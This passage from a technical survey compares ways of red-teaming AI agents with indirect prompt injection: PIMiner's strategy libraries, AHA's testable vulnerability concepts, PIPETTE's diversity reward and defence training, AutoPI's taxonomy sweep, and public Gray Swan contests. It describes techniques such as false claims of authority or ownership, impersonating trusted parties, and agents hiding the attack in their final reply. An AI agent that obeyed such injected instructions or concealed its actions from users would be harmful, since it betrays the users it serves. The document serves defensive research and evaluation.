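Wang and colleagues built the library from eight dataset-model pairs. The datasets were 20 scenarios from AgentDojo and 20 from IPIArena, which draws on the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The models were GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then froze the library and tested PIMiner on 21 other scenarios from IPIArena and 30 others from AgentDojo.

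The table shows how many scenarios PIMiner broke within ten attempts. The ranges are 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which work reasonably well for small samples.

| Target | Used to build the library? | IPIArena, of 21 | AgentDojo, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 16 (76%; 55–89%) | 26 (87%; 70–95%) |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 13 (62%; 41–79%) | 16 (53%; 36–70%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 9 (43%; 24–63%) | 12 (40%; 25–58%) |
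| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 1 (5%; 1–23%) | 1 (3%; 1–17%) |

There are too few scenarios to tell whether GPT-5.1 or Sonnet 4.5 is more robust, but Opus 4.5 clearly resisted this attacker better than the other three did.

The intervals probably understate the uncertainty because they treat the scenarios as independent. Although the library was frozen, the shared memory kept changing during the test, so one early success could help the attacker in many later scenarios. PIMiner needs no training on a new target beforehand, but it still learns about the target during the test.

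PIMiner did about as well as PISmith's trained attackers. On AgentDojo, its ASR@10 was 73% against GPT-4o-mini, compared with PISmith's 78%, and 63% against GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 81%. PIMiner led only on GPT-5-nano, by 53% to 38%, and that was the only one of the three models used to build its library. A PISmith attacker with more varied training reached 52% on the same model. Still, PIMiner used one library for all three targets, while PISmith needed a separately trained attacker for each.

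### How much the library contributes

Opus 4.7 is a far stronger attacker than the small models behind RL-Hammer and PISmith, so it might have done well without a library. Wang and colleagues tested the library's contribution with two other Claude models as attackers, against four targets that weren't used to build it. The library and shared memory together raised the average ASR@10 on IPIArena by about 20 percentage points with Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and 18 with Sonnet 4.6. Each also helped on its own. The team didn't repeat this test with Opus 4.7, so it's unknown how much the library contributed to the main results.

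The router mainly saves money. It cut the attacker's input by 43% with Haiku and 61% with Sonnet, while ASR fell by 1.2 points with Haiku and rose by 7.5 points with Sonnet. With at most 84 test cases per attacker, 1.2 points is about one case and 7.5 points is about six.

The library also helps attacker models from other companies. Wang and colleagues gave it to six models from the Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek families, each running PAIR's simpler search against GPT-4o-mini, and all six improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack success rate rose from 14% to 52%, or from 3 scenarios to 11. But GPT-4o-mini was the easiest IPIArena target in the study, and the gains might be smaller against a more resistant model.

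### AHA's testable explanations

A strategy file records where an attack worked, but its explanation of why may be wrong. For example, an agent might obey a message supposedly from an administrator because it trusts administrators, or because it never checks who is allowed to request that action. Which explanation is right affects where else the agent is likely to fail and how to fix it.

AHA stores each suspected weakness as a "vulnerability concept". The first version of *Agent Hacks Agent* (July 2026) lists five parts for each concept: a claim about why the attack works, the condition that enables it, an observation that would refute the claim (the falsifier), a prediction of where else the weakness will appear, and the evidence so far. One concept claims that agents accept a statement of ownership in place of proof. Its enabling condition is that nothing independently authorises the action,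 and the claim is refuted if the agent checks the ownership. This concept had eight confirmations and no refutations.

Before designing an attack, AHA writes down a hypothesis and what result would refute it, so it can't invent an explanation after seeing the result. It runs the attack in a sandbox, and a separate reviewing agent marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. A successful attack doesn't count as a confirmation if it worked for a reason other than the one hypothesized. Every ten rounds, another agent checks for problems such as vague hypotheses and attacks that exploit the scoring.

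With $C$ confirmations and $F$ refutations, a concept enters the final store only if at least one confirmed attack succeeded, $C \ge 3$, and

$$\frac{C+1}{C+F+2} \ge 0.6.$$

Three confirmations and one refutation give 0.67, which is enough. A second refutation lowers it to 0.57. AHA links related concepts in a graph and keeps refuted ideas so that it doesn't waste attempts on them in later rounds.

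The verdicts come from language models, and Mao and colleagues don't report a human check of them. They also don't report how often the transfer predictions were correct, although AHA uses those predictions to choose some of its experiments.

### What the frozen store achieved

Mao and colleagues ran AHA on three test sets, using three models in each of two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The models were MiniMax M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the results don't cover Claude or GPT models. The test set AgentHazard consists of direct requests from a malicious user, AgentDyn of indirect injections, and DTap of both. The 18 combinations of test set, model and harness yielded 117 concepts, which the team grouped into eight families. False claims of authorisation appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations.

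The team then froze each store and allowed one attack per held-out case, without feedback. The rates are averages over the three models. The competing methods search for attacks and keep a different kind of record.

| Test set | Harness | AHA | Best rival | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | Claude Code | 77.4% | 58.5% | 65.2% |
| | Codex | 74.8% | 64.5% | 54.8% |
| AgentDyn | Claude Code | 25.0% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
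| | Codex | 20.2% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| DTap | Claude Code | 47.6% | 41.5% | 48.6% |
| | Codex | 36.7% | 34.7% | 37.1% |

AHA averaged 47.0% and used fewer trial attacks than any rival method. The strongest rival, AutoRISE, averaged 32.8%. But replaying the attacks published with the test sets averaged 37.0%, which is higher than any rival method and reduces AHA's lead from 14 points to 10. On DTap, replaying these attacks did slightly better than AHA.

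Part of AHA's lead over most rivals comes from a stronger model. AHA ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while all the rivals except AutoRISE wrote their attacks with Qwen 3.7 Max. When AHA switched to Qwen against DeepSeek V4 Pro, it tied with the best of these rivals on AgentHazard and led by six cases out of 56 on AgentDyn and by one out of 98 on DTap. The lead over AutoRISE is more convincing because AutoRISE used the same models as AHA.

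The held-out cases weren't entirely new either. Each attacker goal in AgentDyn's shopping and GitHub domains appears in 20 cases. The team held out only 18 cases per domain, so every goal in those tests also appeared in the cases available for discovery.

Removing the falsifier lowered the ASR by 13.4 points on average, which suggests that testing explanations produces more reusable attacks. The agent that audits every ten rounds also seems to help. In one setting, removing it barely changed the success rate during discovery (74.0% to 72.5%) but cut the held-out rate from 75.6% to 57.8%. A tester who judged the store by its success during discovery would have missed that drop, which was the largest of the 18. The average drop was about 6 points.

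### Weights, strategies and logged attacks compared

| | Attacker weights | Written strategies | Logged attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | About 15,000 target queries for PISmith, plus training | At most 1,600 target queries for PIMiner, plus a strong attacker model | Almost nothing beyond the tests that produced them |
| Cost to use | Low, since a small model can write the attacks | Higher, since a strong model must read the files and revise the attacks | Very low |
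| Readability | None | High | Shows what worked but not why |
| Ability to adapt | Writes attacks for new scenarios, but may need retraining for new models | Can suit both new scenarios and new models, especially with feedback | Very limited |
| Ageing | Loses strength on new models, but can serve as a starting point for training | Scope notes go out of date, but are easy to revise | Quick once developers train against them |
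| Risk if leaked | A ready-made attack generator | Techniques and examples that other models can use | Attacks that work at once on vulnerable versions |

Wang and colleagues put the cost of building PIMiner's library at about $20, but that covers only queries to the target models. Without a Claude Code subscription, the attacker, router and digester would have cost roughly another $127. Most of that would have gone to attacks on 160 scenario runs, at about 72 cents each. Testing adds further costs because every new scenario needs a capable attacker, though they reduce these costs by using less reasoning effort. A trained 4-billion-parameter attacker may therefore be cheaper for a large suite that mostly tests one model.

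Readable records can guide repairs. Mao and colleagues wrote patches aimed at the enabling conditions AHA had found, such as a missing authorisation check. On AgentHazard, the combined patches cut the ASR by 41 points, 14 more than the best general-purpose filter. But they replayed the same attacks after patching and didn't let AHA look for new ones, so the patches haven't been tested against an adaptive attacker.

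A readable record can also help explain why a logged attack stops working after an update. The developer may have fixed the weakness, or the attack's text may no longer suit the harness. If the record includes the condition thought to have enabled the attack, the tester can check whether that condition still holds. This check is less useful if the original explanation was wrong.

Logs may gain little variety as they grow. In *PIPETTE* (2026), the range of techniques in logs from RL-Hammer and PISmith stopped growing early in training.

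Strategy libraries may be the most dangerous of the three to leak. PIMiner's files contain complete working attacks and instructions for adapting them, and the test with PAIR showed that other companies' models can use them. Weights are less convenient to use, but an open 4-billion-parameter model doesn't need expensive hardware. A team that wants to share its findings could publish the scope notes and known failures while keeping the templates and examples private.

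### Whether a library overfits to its past targets

PIMiner's router uses each file's record of which models the strategy has beaten. The library could therefore favour techniques that suit its past targets and miss weaknesses in other models. Two of the seven strategies account for about 80% of the library's examples, and all eight examples of impersonating someone the agent already trusts came from Sonnet 4.5.

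The results on new models are evidence against severe overfitting. PIMiner succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 than against Sonnet 4.5, and the gains from its two kinds of memory were all on unseen targets. *Genesis* (2025), which tested web agents, found that a library built with one model and used with another nearly always beat having no library. But comparing against no library is a weak test, and none of these results show how much better PIMiner would have done with the new models in its history.

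Opus 4.5 is the hardest case to interpret because it may be very robust, or it may have weaknesses that the seven strategies don't cover. Wang and colleagues say their ranking of models broadly matches the competition's, which supports the first explanation. Yet *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* also found that the most successful strategies differed between model families. Letting the digester learn from attacks on Opus 4.5, then testing on new scenarios, would help to show which explanation is right.

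AHA offers a more direct test because it built a separate store for each model. Mao and colleagues ran every store against all three models in Claude Code, using AgentHazard's direct attacks. Bold marks the model on which AHA built each store.

| Store built on | MiniMax M2.7 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | **75.6%** | 43.3% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.3% | **71.1%** | 70.0% |
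| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.7% | 71.1% | **85.6%** |

On average, another model's store achieved 88% of the success rate of a model's own store, but results varied widely. DeepSeek's store worked better against MiniMax than MiniMax's own store did. MiniMax's store did much worse against Kimi than Kimi's own, even though it had 16 concepts and Kimi's had only four. A tester with only MiniMax's store would have concluded that DeepSeek was safer than MiniMax, although DeepSeek was the more vulnerable of the two when each was attacked with its own store.

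Changing the harness mattered less, with stores moved between Claude Code and Codex doing 6 to 9 points worse than stores built on the harness under test. Changing the type of task could matter far more. In Claude Code, concepts from DTap succeeded only 7.7% of the time on AgentDyn, less often than AgentDyn's own static attack.

PIMiner could also miss a strategy that fails on one model but works on a later version. After the failure, the digester narrows the strategy's scope, which makes the router less likely to try it on similar models. The published tests don't examine this risk. A tester could reduce it by sometimes ignoring the scope notes and by attacking some scenarios from the blank template even when a strategy seems to fit.

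## Many attacks, few techniques: the PIPETTE experiment

A store of successful attacks can keep growing long after it stops gaining new techniques. *PIPETTE*, a November 2026 paper from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, tested the effect of training a model on such a store.

The team ran RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train an attacker by reinforcement learning, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks from AgentDyn. They kept every attack that worked. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and produced 4,282, although it made twice as many attempts.

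They then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attacks that were new to both. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two, TAP and a genetic algorithm, are searches that made about 250 attempts per task. The most successful attack against each copy hijacked the one trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks and the one trained on RL-Hammer's collection in 11.

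### The 40 tasks and the four setups

The team picked these 40 tasks because fixed attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B on them. They took ten from each AgentDojo environment, preferring tasks where the agent had also finished the user's job, and used the same 40 for every model. This selection saved computation, but it means the result of 19 out of 40 doesn't estimate AgentDojo's overall hijacking rate. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) calls the experiment a small stress test on known weak spots.

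The team repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to copy correct actions. Each cell gives the number of tasks, out of 40, that the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker, described below.

| Model and training method | PISmith's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
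|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 8 | 6 | 2 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker model in three of the four setups, but this is weak support for the main result. Outside the top row, the gaps are only one or two tasks. On Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks). Only the Qwen rows compare a much larger collection with a smaller one, and those two rows have opposite results. If every setup were a coin flip, RL-Hammer would win at least three of the four about 31% of the time.

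### Why the comparison needs a paired test

If we treat 19 out of 40 and 11 out of 40 as results from two separate sets of tasks, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.105. A gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if the two models were equally vulnerable.

But both models faced the same tasks, and some tasks are easier to hijack whichever model is defending. A task on which attackers hijacked both models, or neither, doesn't help to tell the models apart, so a paired test such as McNemar's uses only the tasks on which they hijacked just one. If the models were equally vulnerable, either would be equally likely to be the one hijacked on each of those tasks.

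The totals fix the difference between the two kinds of disagreement at eight tasks, but not how many disagreements there were. The p-value depends heavily on that number:

| Both models hijacked | Only the PISmith-trained model | Only the RL-Hammer-trained model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 11 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 19 | 11 | 0.20 |

The same totals could therefore be fairly strong evidence or hardly any, so a paper making this kind of comparison should publish the outcome for each task. It should also pair results from the same attack, since each model's worst result may come from a different attack.

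Even a paired test would probably overstate the certainty. The 40 tasks contain only 17 attacker goals, and all ten Slack tasks share one goal, so a single weakness could account for several hijackings. The results also depend on chance in the training, and revealing that effect would take several retrained copies per collection rather than more test tasks.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that more attacks make a model safer, because PISmith's collection had two thirds more attacks and covered twice as many tasks but brought no clear benefit. It doesn't establish that a larger collection makes a model weaker.

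### How PIPETTE rewards a new technique

The team suspects that both attackers reuse a few techniques across many tasks. To test this, they needed a way to group attacks by technique instead of wording.

A small language model reads each successful attack and writes a short explanation of how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The team then looks for 32 shared vectors, the "dictionary", such that a combination of just a few of them approximates any explanation. With the explanations as the columns of $X$, the dictionary as $D$ and the combinations as $\Gamma$, the program solves

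$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises poor approximations, and the second penalises using many dictionary entries at once. Each entry stands for one technique, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished or presenting the attacker's goal as an item in the workflow. One attack can combine several techniques.

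When a new attack succeeds, the program finds the five entries closest to it. A second language model grades how completely they explain the attack, and the program converts the grade to an explainability score $E$ between 0 and 1. On top of the usual reward for success, the attacker earns a bonus of

$$r_{\text{new}} = \text{success}\times(1-E),$$

where success is 1 or 0. A reworded old technique has an $E$ near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. A failed attack gets no bonus, so the attacker can't profit from writing nonsense. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old explanations, because otherwise the attacker could earn the bonus again by returning to techniques it had used earlier.

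The same score gives a rough measure of how broad a range of attacks a collection covers. The team calculated how well each collection's dictionary explained ChatInject attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stalled or declined after the first 50 steps. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and ChatInject is only one family of attacks.

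Models trained on PIPETTE's attacks did best in all four setups, but this doesn't isolate the effect of variety. PIPETTE also had the largest collection (8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B), broke the most tasks (70.54%), and drew 12 tasks per training step, where the other two drew four. Training on equal-sized samples from each collection would have been a cleaner test. Damianakis and Psounis cite some evidence of that kind for jailbreaks from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), which found that robustness to unseen attacks improved when a training set of fixed size covered a wider range of techniques.

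### PIPETTE's defence against about 250 tries

The complete PIPETTE system also changes how the defender learns. Before each action, the agent checks whether the data it just read contains instructions and whether its planned tool calls serve the user's request. A further token-level reward favours tokens that the model would produce if told to ignore the injection.

Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models on AgentDojo. The genetic search, allowed up to 248 attempts per task, did better. It hijacked these numbers of the same 40 tasks:

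| Model | Before PIPETTE | With another trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 5 (Meta SecAlign) | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28 | 12 (SecOPD) | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 | – | 4 |

TAP never hijacked a PIPETTE-trained model on more than two tasks. These are large improvements, and they didn't come from the models refusing tasks in general. Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 ordinary user tasks after training, compared with 60 before.

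However, the attacker was a 4-billion-parameter model using public prompts not tailored to PIPETTE, whereas Nasr and colleagues ran a similar search with Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 queries. A stronger attacker might well find more weaknesses, especially any that the training introduced, since the team never ran a second round of red-teaming against the hardened model.

### AutoPI's search along a taxonomy

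PIPETTE learns its groups of techniques from attacks it has already found. AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis published the same month, starts from a fixed taxonomy, PIAtlas. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) organises PIAtlas by the part of an injection an attacker can change while asking for the same thing: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how readable it is when inspected, the reason given to comply, the situation it describes, and the form of response it demands. These six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, to which AutoPI adds one more.

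For each scenario, AutoPI first tries the benchmark's own template if there is one. A language model then writes one short injection for every sub-technique. If none succeeds, the model rewrites each of them up to three times, using another model's diagnosis of the failure. AutoPI makes at most $1 + 132 \times 4 = 529$ attempts and stops at the first success. A version that uses less compute skips the taxonomy and only refines the template. Neither version needs training.

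Coverage is the share of techniques that appear in at least one successful attack. Damianakis and Psounis compared several attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6 35B as the defender:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered, of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 10.4% | 5 | 5.0 |
| Attacker from *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| AutoPI, template only | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
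| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |

For the "scenarios broken" column, every attacker except the single-attempt template could use at most as much compute as the full sweep, including any training. The coverage figures come from separate runs in which PIMiner and the *Climbing the Hill* attacker could make more attempts.

The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep but used ten fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority, which supports the suspicion that its training had refined one basic approach.

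Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the numbers are too small to rank the attackers. The paper's abstract claims a success rate 20% to 50% higher than the rivals', but that is a difference of one or two scenarios out of 97. The full sweep broke six, PIMiner and the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke five each, and *AutoDojo* broke four. The fixed template alone also broke four.

AutoPI shows that a deliberate search finds techniques that success-driven attackers miss, but Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a defender on the results. No one has yet tested whether training on the extra techniques would make a model more robust.

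### Four ways to count the same attacks

RL-Hammer's diversity rewards showed that an attacker can score well on differences in wording, or on embedding distance, without changing its technique. Embedding distance also depends on the embedding model. Damianakis and Psounis used two embedding models to compare equal samples of successful attacks from AutoPI's full sweep and PIMiner. The two methods were level on the effective number of distinct attacks under one model, but PIMiner was ahead under the other.

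Technique labels come closer to what a defender has to learn, but they leave out where the attack enters and what it achieves. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. Damianakis and Psounis report that an ASPIRE search that concentrated on known weaknesses had a higher success rate than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

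A tester can also replay every attack on several defenders and group the attacks by which defenders they defeat. This requires no taxonomy or judgement about meaning, but it takes many more runs, including repeats to keep chance successes from creating false groups.

Suppose a tester has 100 successful attacks, each worded differently. A labeller sorts them into 12 techniques. The tester then replays them on defenders A, B and C, and finds that 70 defeat only A, 25 defeat A and B, and 5 defeat all three. Grouped by which defenders they defeat, the attacks fall into 3 kinds.

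All three counts are correct, but they suit different purposes. Most of the 100 attacks are redundant for comparing A, B and C. The 12 techniques are a better guide to how much a model can learn in training. The count of 3 depends on the choice of defenders. A fourth defender might resist half of the 70 attacks that had looked identical, so keeping only three attacks would lose information about untested models.

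In this example, the number of groups found using embedding distance depends on how close two attacks must be to count as the same.

### How far to trust technique labels

The count depends on the taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes a heuristic and say that merging social engineering with scenario framing, for instance, would still make sense. The PIPETTE team also chose its dictionary size of 32 entries from 16, 32 and 64, so that number isn't comparable with AutoPI's 31 techniques.

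The problem is worse for AutoPI because the same taxonomy guides its search and scores the result. Damianakis and Psounis partly address this by labelling each attack from its finished text alone, without the sub-technique that prompted it; 78% of the successful sweep attacks used the intended technique. They also compared equal numbers of successes, which reduced AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from the headline figure of nine techniques to 2.5. That smaller lead is probably real under this taxonomy.

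The labelling model adds its own errors. AutoPI's labels come from three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5, and a technique counts if at least two calls find it. The calls agreed closely (0.90 for techniques, where 1 is perfect), but calls to one model can share the same mistakes. In the separate labelling for PIAtlas, the model's labels for 300 attacks closely matched the first author's, with an F1 score of 0.92 for techniques (F1 combines missed and false labels). That author also helped write the taxonomy, so an outsider might agree less. A safety filter also blocked some of the AutoPI labelling, which removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios from the comparison and may have hidden some of PIMiner's techniques.

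Labels can still be useful for comparing attackers if the taxonomy, the labelling model and the sample size stay the same. A second labelling model and a human from outside the project could check some of the labels.

Training defenders would be a more independent way to check the labels. If a label corresponds to a real weakness, a model trained on some attacks with that label should resist other attacks with the same label better than attacks without it. Neither paper ran this test, though PIPETTE's hijacking counts don't depend on labels, because AgentDojo's code checks whether each attack succeeded.

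## Suites collected in public competitions

PIPETTE and AutoPI both try to make a program generate more varied attacks. Another way to get variety is to offer prize money and have many people attack the same agents. Gray Swan, the outside company that tested Astra with OpenAI, runs such contests on its Arena website. The first, in September and October 2024, focused on jailbreaks and had 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan. Two later contests targeted agents, and researchers built a suite of human-written attacks from each.

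Both suites are prone to the selection bias described in the opening section, which makes the models in the contest look worse than equally robust models that were not in it.

### The two contests on agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, in which participants could attack through the user's own messages or through third-party content. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues) describes the other contest, which lasted three weeks and allowed only indirect injections. In most of its scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack by giving the user a final reply that showed no sign of it.

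| | Agent red-teaming challenge | Indirect prompt injection challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Recorded successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attacks in the resulting suite | 4,700 | 2,679 |

In the first contest, participants broke every model in every scenario. In the second, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13 of them.

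The two contests had nearly the same attack success rate (ASR) per attempt, at about 3.4% for Zou and colleagues' contest and 3.2% for the other. Theirs looks far more successful because they count successes per user session, which gives an average ASR of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones.

Neither contest measured the risk to ordinary users. In the indirect contest, attackers saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Most of the models ran with reasoning off, and Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally protect their products.

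### Judging the submissions

The first contest judged attacks with code, a majority vote of three language models, or both. Participants who disagreed with a verdict could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. In the second contest, code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10.

People competing for money look for loopholes in the judging, much as trained attackers do. In one scenario from the first contest, participants had to make the agent write in French, which its instructions forbade. One participant passed by having it repeat "week-end" a hundred times. In another scenario, participants had to make the agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. One convinced it that the product was ten times as concentrated, so the price seemed fair.

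Such errors matter most for robust models. If the judges wrongly counted one attempt in 1,000 as a success, whichever model was defending, false successes would make up about 1% of the recorded successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro but a fifth of those against Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues used a stricter judge to pick attacks for their suite, which should have removed some of these errors.

### From submissions to a suite

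Zou and colleagues sampled up to five successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum is 4,840, so their 4,700 attacks are spread almost evenly across the models.

Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks per combination, but many combinations with robust models had fewer than nine. The suite includes 344 attacks found on Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to that model's maximum of 369, and 44 found on Opus 4.5. A model's average score on this suite therefore mostly reflects attacks that people found on weaker models.

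Both teams keep much of their material private. Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard, refreshed through later contests, to prevent misuse and overfitting to known attacks. For the indirect contest, access depends on who is asking:

| Who | What they get |
|---|---|
| The public | The scenarios and evaluation code, plus 95 attacks |
| Participating AI companies | All attack data on their own models and on open-weight models |
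| The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Everything |
| Other developers | A test on the full suite, on request |

The 95 public attacks all succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL and failed against every closed model. This makes them fairly safe to publish, but their success rate against the contest's closed models would be near zero by construction, so they are of little use for testing a robust model.

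Giving companies the attacks on their own models helps them fix weaknesses, but it also lets them train on part of the test.

### Transfer from robust and weak models

Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 attacks on all 13 models and on two that hadn't been in the contest. (Three of the original models and one of the new ones can't read images, so they skipped the scenarios that need them.) This table gives the success rates for attacks found on some of the models:

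| Attacks found on | Number of attacks | Success against Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% against each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% against Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% against more vulnerable models |

Attacks from robust models clearly transferred better. Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in their contest. They also found that attacks transferred well between related models, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In a 2025 talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

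Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for weak ones. The results fit this explanation, but the way people competed may also have raised the transfer rates, since participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for the next. The team also removed identical texts only within the same model and scenario, so one text could enter the suite under several models and then count as transferring between them.

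Robust targets helped RL-Hammer's attackers less reliably. People may do better because they start from techniques that have already worked on other models.

For testing a new robust model, the 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 are probably more informative than the 276 from Qwen3 VL. But 44 is a small sample. If half of them succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 64%, even if all 44 were independent.

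### Why the source model looks worse

Suppose a contest includes three equally robust models, A, B and C, and the organisers keep 100 successful attacks against each. An attack works only 60% of the time when rerun on the model it originally beat, because a model's behaviour varies between runs and some attacks first succeeded by luck. It works 20% of the time on any other model. Model D, released after the contest, is just as robust as the other three.

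| Attacks found on | Successes against A | Successes against D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| Total, of 300 | 100 (33%) | 60 (20%) |

A looks much more vulnerable than D, although the two are equally robust. If $w$ is the share of the suite that came from A, $r$ the success rate on the source model and $t$ the success rate on other models, the gap is

$$w(r-t).$$

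The bias here is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.6-0.2)$, or about 13 percentage points. It would be 40 points if A were the only source, and about 3 points with 13 equal sources. Collecting attacks on many models therefore reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

In the indirect contest, about 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the suite, succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least 22 of these were among the 44 that people had found by attacking Opus itself. On the rest of the suite, the success rate against Opus was at most 1.7%, so an equally robust model that had not been in the contest would have looked about a third less vulnerable.

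For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect can't be as large in relative terms. Of the attacks in the suite, 45% succeeded against it, and even if all 344 that had first been collected against it worked again, the success rate of the others would still be about 37%. Against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest, 16% succeeded. Selection therefore explains only part of the difference between the two models, and the newer one seems to resist these attacks better. But the 16% doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would do against people trying to break it specifically.

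The same bias affects the headline result of the first contest's suite. Zou and colleagues report that a single attack per scenario broke most models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and that ten attacks raised this to nearly 100%. The suite has about 107 attacks per scenario, and up to five of them had already beaten the model under test. With five, a random draw of ten attacks has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a draw of 100 is practically certain to. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are better evidence, because neither model was in the contest and both also proved highly vulnerable.

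### Earlier tests written to defeat a model

Language researchers ran into this problem before anyone held contests on agents. For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues paid crowd workers to write questions about short passages. If the model answered correctly, the worker had to try again, so only questions that the model got wrong entered the data set. The team built three data sets this way, one each against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

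By construction, each model gave no exactly correct answers on its own set. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed. A retrained copy is about the closest available substitute for a new model of equal ability. On the test questions, the copies' exactly correct answers averaged 12% for BiDAF, 19% for BERT and 16% for RoBERTa.

The gap between 0% and 19% comes entirely from selection, since the new copies of BERT were no better at reading than the old one. But 19% is very low for a model that got 83% on ordinary questions. Most of the difficulty therefore didn't depend on which copy of BERT the workers had attacked.

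The choice of target could reverse a ranking. After training on all the collected data, BERT did slightly better than RoBERTa on the questions written against RoBERTa (43.0% to 41.6%), but RoBERTa did better on the questions written against BERT (55.1% to 52.1%).

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, followed this up with 18 models. They took four existing test sets and removed the questions that were easy for one model, then repeated this with each of the other models. Filtering with stronger models generally left tests that were harder for all the models. But when a model was tested on a set it had been used to filter, it usually dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also depended on which model was used as the filter.

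On the two test sets with individual human labels, stronger filters also left more questions on which people disagreed about the right answer. Some of the "hardest" questions may therefore have been ambiguous or mislabelled rather than difficult, a problem similar to the judging errors in the agent contests.

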